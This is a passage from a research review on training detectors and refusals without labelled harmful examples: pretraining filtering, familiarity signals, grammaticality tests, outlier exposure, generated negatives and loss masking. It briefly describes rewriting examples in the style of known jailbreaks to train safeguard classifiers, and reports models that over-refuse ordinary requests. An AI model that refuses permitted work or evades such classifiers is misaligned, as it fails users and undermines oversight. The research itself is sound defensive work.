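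They then tested whether the models could learn to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

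This result is evidence against Wu's view that developers should teach a model undesirable material and then train it how to respond. But a refusal rate can double only if it starts at 50% or less, so the unfiltered model still answered at least half of the health questions after it was trained to refuse them. More refusal training might have narrowed the gap.

The document-filtered model's failure also depended partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and performed only slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

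A more important gap is that the ordinary requests were mostly about topics covered in the models' training data. A model that refuses any unfamiliar topic should also refuse a harmless question about an obscure board game. Rathi and Radford didn't test this, so the low refusal rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that the models had learned to refuse medicine in particular.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

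Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusal training asks a filtered model to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. They don't trace how a network would come to represent this difference, but ordinary training offers one possibility. At each position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. If *h* is the model's final activation vector and *p*(*v*) is the probability it gave to a wrong token *v*, the output vector for *v* changes by

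−η *p*(*v*) *h*,

where η is the learning rate. A token that is never the correct answer gets only these downward pushes, so all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction, whatever they mean.

Unfamiliar tokens can be only part of the explanation. The tokenizer splits many medical words into pieces that also occur in other words, and the filter removes "virus" from a page about influenza but should keep it on a page about computer security. The model must therefore also detect unfamiliar combinations of tokens.

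If the models recognise medicine mainly by its unfamiliarity, they should have trouble telling one removed subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with texts on neurology and infectious disease from medRxiv, a site for medical research papers. Probes on models trained with token filtering separated these subjects from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model did, but they were substantially worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

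The result also suggests that the probes weren't just learning lists of medical words from the labels. A probe that could learn such lists should also have learned that "neuron" belongs to neurology and "pathogen" to infectious disease.

Document-filtered models did not have this trouble with the two subjects. That fits the explanation, because their training data still contained plenty of medical words on the pages that passed the filter. But it also means these models probably recognise medicine from what they learned about it, as an unfiltered model does. Unfamiliarity can therefore explain only the token-filtering results.

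The test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. In the main probe experiment, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed as the models got larger, and the same might happen here.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned from medical text the filter missed. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model would train on about 36 billion tokens. If a tenth of those were medical and the filter missed a tenth of the medical ones, 360 million would remain. That could be enough to teach a model roughly what medical writing looks like, though not enough to pass an exam. A model with this rough knowledge might also confuse neurology with infectious disease, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

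### Evidence from invented names

Models with ordinary pretraining provide better support for the familiarity mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown groups by whether Google's Gemma 2 models could state facts about them. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features active on only one of these two groups. One feature was active on unknown names of all four types, including the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

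Ferrando and colleagues found the "known" and "unknown" features in the base model, before any chat training. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest chat model, it refused almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The researchers conclude that chat training uses a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced. Token removal could give refusal training a similar signal for all of medicine.

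*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a similar signal in twelve newer models, using real and invented Polish names. In Gemma-4-12B, moving the activations one way along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused without intervention, although probes could tell real names from invented ones in every model family. A model can therefore represent something as unfamiliar and still answer confidently, unless its training connects unfamiliarity to refusal.

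### Lies, manipulation, code and weapons

If the explanation is right, filtering should make undesirable material only a little harder to recognize when it has its own vocabulary, and harder still when it uses familiar words.

| Removed from pretraining | What would be new to the model | Predicted recognition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Terms and facts | Good for the field, poor within it | Tested |
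| Toxic remarks | A hostile use of familiar words | Weaker | Tested with toxic text reduced, not eliminated |
| Lies | False combinations of familiar names and facts | Poor | Tested in very small models |
| Manipulation | An improper aim behind ordinary persuasion | Poor | Conjecture |
| Insecure code | A missing check among familiar commands | Poor | Conjecture |
| Weapons knowledge | Technical terms, if the filter removes the whole field | Good for the field, poor within it | Conjecture |

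In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for lies. They trained small transformers on pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, such as "the capital of France" to "Paris". In most pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. They used labelled examples to test whether a linear classifier could separate true pairs from false ones using the model's activations.

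With 99% true pairs, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a direction separating true from false appeared only after about 7,500. The direction took longer to appear with 99.9% true pairs and never appeared with 100%.

The reason is that a false first statement warns the model that the second will be false too. If a share ρ of pairs is true and there are very many possible attributes, keeping track of truth reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

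−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 0.081 bits at 99% true, 0.011 at 99.9% and zero at 100%. With no false statements, the model has nothing to gain from tracking truth. (A simpler version with fixed attention did separate true from false even then. When the attention could also learn, it soon stopped taking in the earlier words.)

Whether lies are rare or absent in the training data may therefore matter a great deal. No filter could remove every falsehood from web text, so a real model would be closer to the 99.9% case, although real falsehoods don't come in such neat pairs. Even with no lies in its training data, a model that has memorised "Paris" would give "Rome" a very low probability. That low probability could expose the lie where the probe fails, but only for facts the model has learned.

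Surprise is less useful for detecting plausible errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. When a misleading association in the training data causes an error, the internal process resembles the recall of a fact. The familiarity explanation would predict this for falsehoods built from familiar material.

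The available evidence on insecure code and manipulation comes from detectors on models with ordinary pretraining. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor missed nearly all the insecure code, and T3 did poorly on XSTest's ordinarily worded unsafe questions. Both methods measure how unfamiliar a text is, so these failures are expected. But Feng and colleagues' guard model, which was trained on labelled examples of other misconduct, caught most attempts to control the user even though its training data included no such attempts. Such training can therefore let a detector recognise misconduct despite familiar wording.

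The prediction for weapons knowledge depends on how much the filter removes. Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by 33% relative to chance, but we can't infer from lost knowledge whether a model would recognise a weapons question. If a developer removed all of virology, a question about vaccines might look as unfamiliar as one about making a virus more contagious, and the medRxiv test suggests that the model would have trouble telling them apart. If the developer removed only the dangerous parts, the question about making a virus more contagious would mostly use biology terms the model already knew, and recognising it would be more like recognising toxicity.

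Rathi and Radford accept that their method doesn't give fine control over several removed fields, but say the method is enough for refusal, because the model should refuse whenever it has no answer. That is reasonable if the developer is willing to have the model refuse questions across the whole field, but a developer who wants it to answer vaccine questions needs a method that makes finer distinctions.

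### Recognition without labels

Like the probes, the refusal training used labelled examples of the removed field, so neither tests detection without negative examples.

Refusal training also shows the model some of the material that the filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest model trained with token removal needed only about 230,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model does. Short questions paired with refusals should teach the model much less about medicine than articles do, but a developer would need to check this.

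If unfamiliarity is the signal, detection may not require labelled examples. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how surprising *New York Times* descriptions of historical events were to the model, and found that events after its training period were more surprising. This measurement requires no labelled examples of modern text, but it doesn't show whether unfamiliar text is about a new weapon or a new vaccine.

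A stricter test would be to train a familiarity probe on real and invented place names, as Brzezinka's method allows, and then apply it to medical questions in a model trained with token removal. The probe would have seen no medical examples, so success would be much stronger evidence for Rathi and Radford's explanation than their labelled probes provide. The test would also need harmless questions about other unfamiliar subjects, to measure how often the probe raises false alarms.

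## Can a model trained on well-formed sentences tell which are ungrammatical?

Language models trained almost entirely on well-formed sentences usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They do much worse at judging a single sentence on its own, which is what a detector has to do.

Grammar is the oldest case of learning without negative examples. Children hear mostly well-formed sentences, and adults rarely tell them which sentences are wrong. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) recount Noam Chomsky's claim that people learn their language from well-formed sentences alone. If he is right, Gold's theorem implies that children must have some other help, such as built-in assumptions about which languages are possible. A model trained on an encyclopedia is in a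 similar position, because its corpus contains a few mistakes that nobody has marked.

### Minimal pairs

The standard test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ as little as possible except that one is ungrammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, made by filling in templates that linguists had written. A pair might be "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Suppose a model gives the first a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the second 1 × 10⁻¹². Both are tiny because there are so many possible four-word sentences, but the first is 34 times the second, so the model gets the pair right.

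Those two probabilities are invented, but the ratio is typical. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven open models on BLiMP and found an average gap of 3.53 between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, or a factor of 34 in probability.

Guessing would score 50%. Individual people agreed with BLiMP's labels on 88.6% of pairs, and GPT-2, the best of the four models in the original tests, scored 81.5%. White and Arase's much larger models averaged 79.7%. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with implausible meanings and little structural variety. On the first point, Warstadt and colleagues answer that an odd meaning makes both sentences in a pair equally odd.

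### Removing a construction from the corpus

A model may get a pair right only because it has seen many similar sentences. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, tested this by removing constructions from the training text. They made 15 filtered versions of an 83-million-token English Wikipedia corpus, each missing one kind of sentence. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model trained on the rest could still learn that verbs agree with their subjects and see phrases like "a sketch of lights" as objects, but it had to combine the two without seeing an example.

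The filters removed well-formed sentences. Ungrammatical strings such as "A sketch of lights don't appear" were scarce in every version of the corpus, including the unfiltered one, so all the models were trained on almost no negative examples. The models trained on filtered data also lost the positive examples closest to the test.

Patil and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Each model had about 67 million parameters. They trained each type five times on each corpus, and all the corpora had the same number of sentences. The table gives accuracy on the BLiMP pairs that match each filter. In the examples, the ungrammatical version comes after the slash.

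| Removed from training | Example | Transformer accuracy, full corpus | Change, Transformer | Change, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with words like "ever" | Only/Even Bill would ever complain | 91.1% | −13.5 | −4.3 |
| "There are" with common quantifiers | There aren't many/all lights darkening | 95.3% | −12.1 | −16.4 |
| Passives of the tested verbs | Jeffrey's sons are insulted/smiled by Tina | 70.7% | −9.8 | −9.1 |
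| Subjects with a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers | 69.7% | −8.7 | −8.3 |
| Questions with words like "ever" | Should I ever join?/I should ever join | 37.0% | −8.2 | −5.0 |
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | 82.1% | −7.9 | −23.2 |
| "This" or "these", adjective, noun | Tracy praises those lucky guys/guy | 81.3% | −6.4 | −4.3 |
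| The tested nouns as subjects | This goose isn't/weren't bothering Edward | 86.4% | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| "This" or "these" with the tested nouns | Carl cures those/that horses | 87.5% | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Pronouns, by grammatical case | Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne | 90.9% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "At least" and "at most" in objects | No man has revealed more than/at least 5 forks | 70.1% | −1.1 | −4.6 |
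| Pronouns, by clause | Carlos said that Lori helped him/himself | 73.5% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Negation with words like "ever" | Those banks had not/really ever lied | 72.5% | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| Reflexives moved to the front | It's herself who Karen criticized/criticized Karen | 39.2% | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves/herself | 54.2% | +3.3 | −2.8 |

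Filtering lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average for Transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. Both stayed above 50% on 13 of the 15 constructions, and on the other two they had been below 50% even when trained on the full corpus. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can generalise from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that are informative about a construction without containing it.

The average understates the effect in some cases. The filters for the last two rows removed only about one sentence in 10,000, and the Transformers had hardly learned those constructions even without filtering, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The "only" filter removed fewer than one sentence in 1,000, yet Transformer accuracy on one of its two tests fell from 92% to 63%.

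Filtering can also weaken a model's preference for grammatical sentences with little effect on its accuracy. On pairs like "Ann thinks that she/herself looks like Sue", the models were right almost every time, with or without the filter. But the filter reduced the average gap in log-probability from 8.3 to below 5, so the grammatical sentence went from about 4,000 times as probable as the other to about 100 times. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it depends only on which sentence is more probable, but the loss would affect a detector with a fixed threshold.

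### Where does the evidence come from?

Oba and colleagues had less encouraging results with invented words. They added sentences containing such a word, written here as "wug", to 16 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether a small model had learned to use it. To learn that Wug is a woman, the model might see the test sentence itself ("Wug has devoted herself"), one with the same structure ("Wug is painting herself") or one with a different structure ("Wug judges her work").

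With up to 100 examples, the first kind generally worked, the second worked for about half of the seven phenomena tested, and the third mostly failed. In one case, more examples worsened the results. After many sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", the model increasingly rejected sentences in which "wug" had an object, apparently because it had learned that nothing comes after the word.

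This is compatible with Patil and colleagues' findings, because their models had to use familiar words in an unfamiliar construction. Oba and colleagues' models had to work out the properties of an unknown word without ordinary clues such as the plural "-s". Restoring that ending raised accuracy on pairs contrasting "this" and "these" from 47% to 80.5%, even before the model had seen the word.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that the models in Patil and colleagues' experiment might have learned from. They trained five Transformers on the same full corpus and used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted for more or less. The basic estimate for sentence *i* is

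(1/*N*) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of training sentences, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on that sentence, *q* is the gradient of the loss on a set of minimal pairs, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. The estimate is large when learning from the sentence also improves the model's choices on the pairs.

For each construction, the researchers excluded the sentences that contained it, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus). This lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for all 15 constructions in all five models. The median difference was about 12 points.

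One influential sentence for the "this" and "these" pairs was "It is not positioned to compete with those products". It has the right structure, but "products" is not one of the tested nouns. Influential sentences shared parts of the tested structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. However, Dai and colleagues chose the sentences using pairs from the same templates as the final test, so part of the drop may come from the templates' wording. The largest drops were mostly in constructions the models had barely learned.

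A model can learn from well-formed sentences that an ungrammatical one is unlikely, because training on each word also lowers the probability of all the alternatives. The training data may never contain "those product", but it contains thousands of cases where a different word follows "those".

### One sentence at a time

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this knowledge shows up in pairs but not in single sentences. Suppose a writer wants to express a message that has probability P(*m*), and makes a slip with a small probability ε, choosing among *K* possible slips. The log-probability of the grammatical sentence is then roughly log P(*m*), and that of a version with one slip is roughly log P(*m*) + log(ε/*K*). Within a pair the message is the same, so it cancels and leaves a difference of log(*K*/ε), which is always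 positive. For a grammatical sentence with message *m*₁ and an unrelated ungrammatical one with message *m*₂, the difference is

log P(*m*₁) − log P(*m*₂) + log(*K*/ε),

and the messages can easily outweigh the last term. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Word frequency has a large effect on the log-probability a model gives a sentence. White and Arase made versions of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. From the version with the most common words to the one with the rarest, average log-probability fell by about 2.6 *per word*, while the gap between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair stayed at about 2.7 *per sentence*. The invented scores below use these averages.

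| Sentence | Grammatical? | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The women read this book | Yes | −30.0 |
| The women read these book | No | −32.7 |
| The jockeys antagonize this reformist | Yes | −42.9 |
| The jockeys antagonize these reformist | No | −45.6 |

The model scores the grammatical sentence higher in both pairs. But any threshold low enough to accept the grammatical sentence about jockeys also accepts "The women read these book". The grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible combinations of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, so the AUROC is 0.75. Differences in sentence length also cause some ungrammatical sentences to score higher than grammatical ones.

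Within pairs, rare words lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare versions. The losses were larger where the model had to know how a particular verb behaves, for instance that "readjust" can be passive and "flounce" can't. People also made more mistakes on the kinds of pair where the models did worse.

Hu and colleagues tested thresholds on real data by pooling the sentences from English test sets and ignoring how they were paired. When the sentences were compared in pairs, GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B chose the grammatical one about 80% of the time. On the pooled sentences, AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with scores that correct for length and word frequency. If the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean catching about 24% of ungrammatical sentences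 at a 5% false alarm rate.

Some linguists see the poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a weakness of the models, because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model that has learned the rules should separate them poorly, since a sentence's probability also depends on its message. Their reply is convincing as an account of what the model knows, but it doesn't help a detector, which receives a sentence without a corrected version for comparison.

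Negative examples largely solve the problem. Warstadt and colleagues note that classifiers trained on about 10,000 sentences labelled for acceptability approach or even exceed individual human agreement on single sentences. Asking a chat model whether a sentence is acceptable can also work better than using its sentence probabilities. White and Arase found that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B ranked 58.9% of sentence pairs correctly by sentence probability, but 88.3% by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether each sentence was acceptable. However, such a model's pretraining data very likely included negative examples, in the form of grammar guides with the mistakes marked.

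### From grammar to abuse

Patil and colleagues' models come closest to having no negative examples at either stage, because they learned from edited text and nobody trained a detector on top of them. Their preferences within pairs show that a model can learn a good deal about what is ungrammatical from acceptable text alone. But the Transformers trained on the full corpus had an average perplexity of 50.4 on BLiMP's grammatical sentences and 53.4 on the ungrammatical ones, so a detector that relied on perplexity would struggle to separate the two.

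A developer could try to supply the missing counterpart by generating small edits of each incoming sentence and checking whether one of them is much more probable. This is reasonable for grammar, because an ungrammatical sentence is usually a failed attempt at a particular grammatical one. But an insult and its polite edit express different messages, so comparing "You people are vermin" with "You people are lovely" mostly measures which message is more common in the training text. A model trained on filtered text might well favour the compliment, but it might also favour "You people are late" over "You people are Belgian" and wrongly flag the second.

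## What can stand in for the missing examples?

A developer with no labelled undesirable text can train a detector on a substitute, such as unrelated text, text written by another model, or an unsorted pool containing some undesirable text. Each substitute is a guess about *q*, the distribution of undesirable inputs, which can't be inferred from acceptable examples. A developer who has undesirable text but doesn't want a language model to imitate it can also leave it in the pretraining data and change what the model learns from it.

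### Unrelated text

Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a large set of outliers to the training data without trying to match the outliers that the detector will meet later. The detector *f* starts as an ordinary classifier that sorts acceptable inputs into *k* classes, such as topics. Fine-tuning then minimises

E_acceptable[ −log *f*_y(*x*) ] + λ E_outlier[ −(1/*k*) Σⱼ log *f*ⱼ(*x*′) ].

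The first term is the usual classification loss for an acceptable input *x* with correct class *y*. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier *x*′ the same probability, 1/*k*, for every class. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 adds 2.03 to the loss, and one that gets a third for each class adds 1.10. The classifier therefore learns to give outliers similar probabilities for every class, and the detector flags any input whose most probable class has a low probability. The weight λ was 1 in the text experiments.

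Those experiments used Wikipedia sentences as the training outliers and other kinds of text as the test outliers. The false alarm rates below are for thresholds that catch 90% of the test outliers.

| Acceptable text | False alarm rate, no outliers in training | False alarm rate, outlier exposure | AUROC, no outliers in training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
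| Short questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The method also works on models that predict data instead of classifying it. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, trained on newspaper text, to spread its predictions evenly over all words when given Wikipedia text. With surprise per word as the score, the false alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 48.5% to about 1%. A version that predicted single characters improved much less, from 99% to 89.4%. The method also helped an image model that had assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758.

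The choice of outliers matters a good deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used copies of acceptable images with added noise, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generator network worked little better. On one set of photographs, the false alarm rate at 95% recall was 32.3% without outliers, 37.3% with generated ones and 11.8% with real ones. Using 30 kinds of outlier image worked better than using 10, but 50 worked hardly better than 30. For text, making the outliers look more like the acceptable examples also helped, because otherwise the network could separate the two by a superficial cue.

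Outlier exposure assumes that undesirable text will look more like the outliers than like the acceptable text. That assumption is easy to satisfy when the acceptable class is narrow, as with short questions. But a chatbot's acceptable inputs include encyclopedia articles, poems, tax questions and code, so a Wikipedia sentence is no longer an outlier. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), a study of image detectors, reports that the method has trouble when the normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies very subtle, and that random photographs are not very informative for finding defects in manufactured goods. Both difficulties apply to detecting harmful prompts, because acceptable prompts are diverse and harmful ones can differ from them only subtly.

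### Invented examples

If unrelated text is too easy to tell apart, a developer can ask a language model to write text that more closely resembles the in-distribution data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Meta's chat model Llama 3 70B write imitation outliers, then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 13B to sort text into three classes. For the toxicity tests, the classes were harmless CivilComments comments, toxic CivilComments comments, and outliers.

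The table gives the share of real outliers that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar text. Abbas and colleagues call this figure FPR95, following the 2017 convention from image detection. The second column shows the best of four scores computed from a classifier trained without outliers.

| Familiar text | Outliers | Missed, no outliers in training | Missed, invented outliers | Missed, real outliers |
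|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CivilComments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| CivilComments | ToxiGen | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | Exchanges about sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical but non-violent chatbot exchanges | Discriminatory and hateful exchanges | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

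The AUROC on ToxiGen was 0.966 with invented outliers, 0.987 with real ones and at most 0.687 with none. The detector learned from the invented outliers to tell CivilComments from ToxiGen, so the score doesn't measure how well it recognises toxicity. Both collections contain toxic and harmless text, and the detector's training data included comments labelled as toxic.

The last two rows are closer to what a developer needs, because the detector has to notice a new kind of harm. Invented examples helped, but the detector still missed more than half of the cases. Abbas and colleagues also produced a separate set of imitations for each kind of outlier, so whoever wrote the prompts knew what the test would contain. In their one test on an unanticipated kind, a detector trained on invented versions of ToxiGen and the maths problems caught every programming task in another collection, but programming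 tasks look very little like online comments.

Developers can also start from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that begins with lists of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted list, which is there to limit false alarms, includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions covering both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then fine-tune one classifier to check prompts and another to check the model's replies as it writes them.

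In automated tests on chemical weapons, a chatbot with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not been trained on, while the chatbot without them refused 14%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. This is the best practical result for invented examples, though the classifiers differ from other guard models only in that a machine wrote most of their negative examples.

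The model that generates the negatives must have learned what undesirable text looks like. As with Steinwart and colleagues' artificial negatives, a classifier trained on the generated examples works only to the extent that they resemble real undesirable text. A rule that names a category doesn't describe the text in it, so the generator has to fill in the details from its own training. Rathi and Radford's model trained without medical text, which gave bullying as the cause of botulism, would be a poor source of examples of medical advice.

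The model that generates the examples must also not refuse to write undesirable text. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones. Generated examples spare the detector's builder from collecting undesirable text, but only because someone else has already trained a model on it.

### An unsorted pool

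Sometimes a developer has undesirable text but doesn't know which texts are undesirable. A crawl of the web or a log of user messages is a mixture of both classes. If a share π of the pool is acceptable, its distribution is

*u*(*x*) = π *p*(*x*) + (1 − π) *q*(*x*).

Dividing *p* by *u* gives

*p*(*x*)/*u*(*x*) = 1 / ( π + (1 − π) *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) ).

For any π below 1, *p*/*u* falls as *q*/*p* rises, so ranking inputs by *p*/*u* is the same as ranking them by *p*/*q*. This likelihood ratio gives the best possible ranking. A developer can estimate *p*/*u* by labeling every text in the pool undesirable and training an ordinary classifier to tell these texts from known acceptable ones. Many of the labels are wrong, but with enough data the errors don't change the order.

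This is called learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Novelty detection: Unlabeled data definitely help* uses it to build a detector with a chosen false alarm rate, without assuming anything about *p*, *q* or π. The developer sets the threshold using acceptable texts held back from training, so they don't need to know how much of the pool is undesirable.

Turning the score into a probability takes more. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled examples are a random selection from all the positive ones, so that every acceptable text has the same chance *c* of carrying a label. Then

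P(labelled | *x*) = *c* · P(acceptable | *x*).

If acceptable texts are never ambiguous, the right-hand side equals *c* for all of them, and the developer can estimate *c* as the classifier's average output on known acceptable texts. If that average is 0.2, a text with an output of 0.05 has a 25% chance of being acceptable. Without a condition like this, the data can't determine π, because a pool that is 90% *p* and 10% *q* is identical to one that is 80% *p* and 20% a different class that is itself half *p* and half *q*.

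The random-selection assumption is often false. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), most data of this kind suffer from selection bias, for instance because the labelled examples were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. If the known acceptable texts follow a distribution *p*′ that differs from *p*, the classifier learns *p*′/*u*, which is low for any kind of harmless text missing from the labelled set. A developer with known acceptable examples in English and a pool in many languages would get a classifier that detects languages other than English. Adding a few acceptable examples of the missing kind may fix this, as 20 Swahili conversations largely did for Feng and colleagues' monitor.

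The method also needs undesirable text in the pool, but filtering removes it. The table shows *p*/*u* for two texts, one a hundred times as probable under *q* as under *p* and the other a hundredth as probable.

| Acceptable share of the pool, π | *p*/*u* for the suspicious text | *p*/*u* for the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 99.99% | 0.99 | 1.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

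At 100%, *u* equals *p* and every text has the same score, however much data the developer collects. The third row is nearly as bad in practice. By Welbl and colleagues' measure, about 0.6% of the documents in C4 are toxic, or about 6,000 in a million. If a filter catches 98% of those, 120 remain. A classifier trained to separate the labelled texts from such a pool is more likely to pick up differences in topic or formatting than toxicity.

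A developer who has filtered a corpus can find negative examples in other data. User messages will contain some abuse, and the documents the filter removed will contain a great deal.

### Keeping the text without imitating it

Filtering removes a text from training altogether, although the developer usually objects only to the model writing such things. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which leaves risky text in the corpus and changes the training loss for it. Each token *x*ᵢ carries a label *l*ᵢ, which is 1 if a classifier considers it risky and 0 otherwise. The loss for a document is

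−Σᵢ [ 1(*l*ᵢ = 1) · *f*(*x*ᵢ) + 1(*l*ᵢ = 0) · log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the tokens before it) ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Ordinary tokens have the usual loss, and *f* determines what the model learns from risky ones.

The masked variant sets *f* to zero, so the model gets no training in predicting risky tokens. The unlikelihood variant sets *f* to log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ | the tokens before it)), which penalises the model for assigning them probability. If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.2, ordinary training adds a loss of 1.61 and pushes the probability up. Masking adds no loss, while unlikelihood training adds 0.22 and pushes the probability down.

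In both variants the risky tokens stay in the model's input. Suppose a forum user calls someone a worthless idiot and a moderator asks for politeness. The model isn't trained to produce the insult, but it is trained to predict the moderator's reply, and it can do that better if its activations register that the previous post was insulting. (Rathi and Radford's loss masking is the same operation as the masked variant, but they used it to take knowledge out of a model.)

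Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B by repeating the end of its pretraining. They started from a late checkpoint, replaced some of the original documents with Reddit threads that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's corpus, and trained for 1,020 more steps on about 4 billion tokens. The threads made up about 212 million of those tokens, or 5%. They used a classifier to score each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1, and divided the Reddit text into 97 million harmless tokens (scores below 0.0001), 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones (scores above 0.99).

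| Model | Harmless Reddit text | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | Worst |
| Harmless Reddit only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | No improvement |
| All Reddit text | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Better |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | Better still |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | Better still |

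The researchers measured how well each model recognised toxicity by the AUROC of linear probes on CivilComments, and measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts. The model trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way wrote by far the most toxic text. Both SLUNG models wrote much less, yet probes detected toxicity better from their activations than from the ordinary model's. The models' order stayed the same after instruction tuning, which improved recognition in all of them.

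The most informative comparison is Wang and colleagues' control, a model trained on harmless Reddit sentences. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment had no similar control. Wang and colleagues' control learned the style of the forum, and its perplexity on new harmless Reddit text fell from 18.8 to 17.2, almost the same as the masked model's 17.1. But it got no better at recognising toxicity. This is good evidence that the toxic text itself made the difference, though it isn't conclusive, because the control had less than half as much Reddit text, and sentences with such low toxicity scores probably avoid the subjects that people on Reddit fight about.

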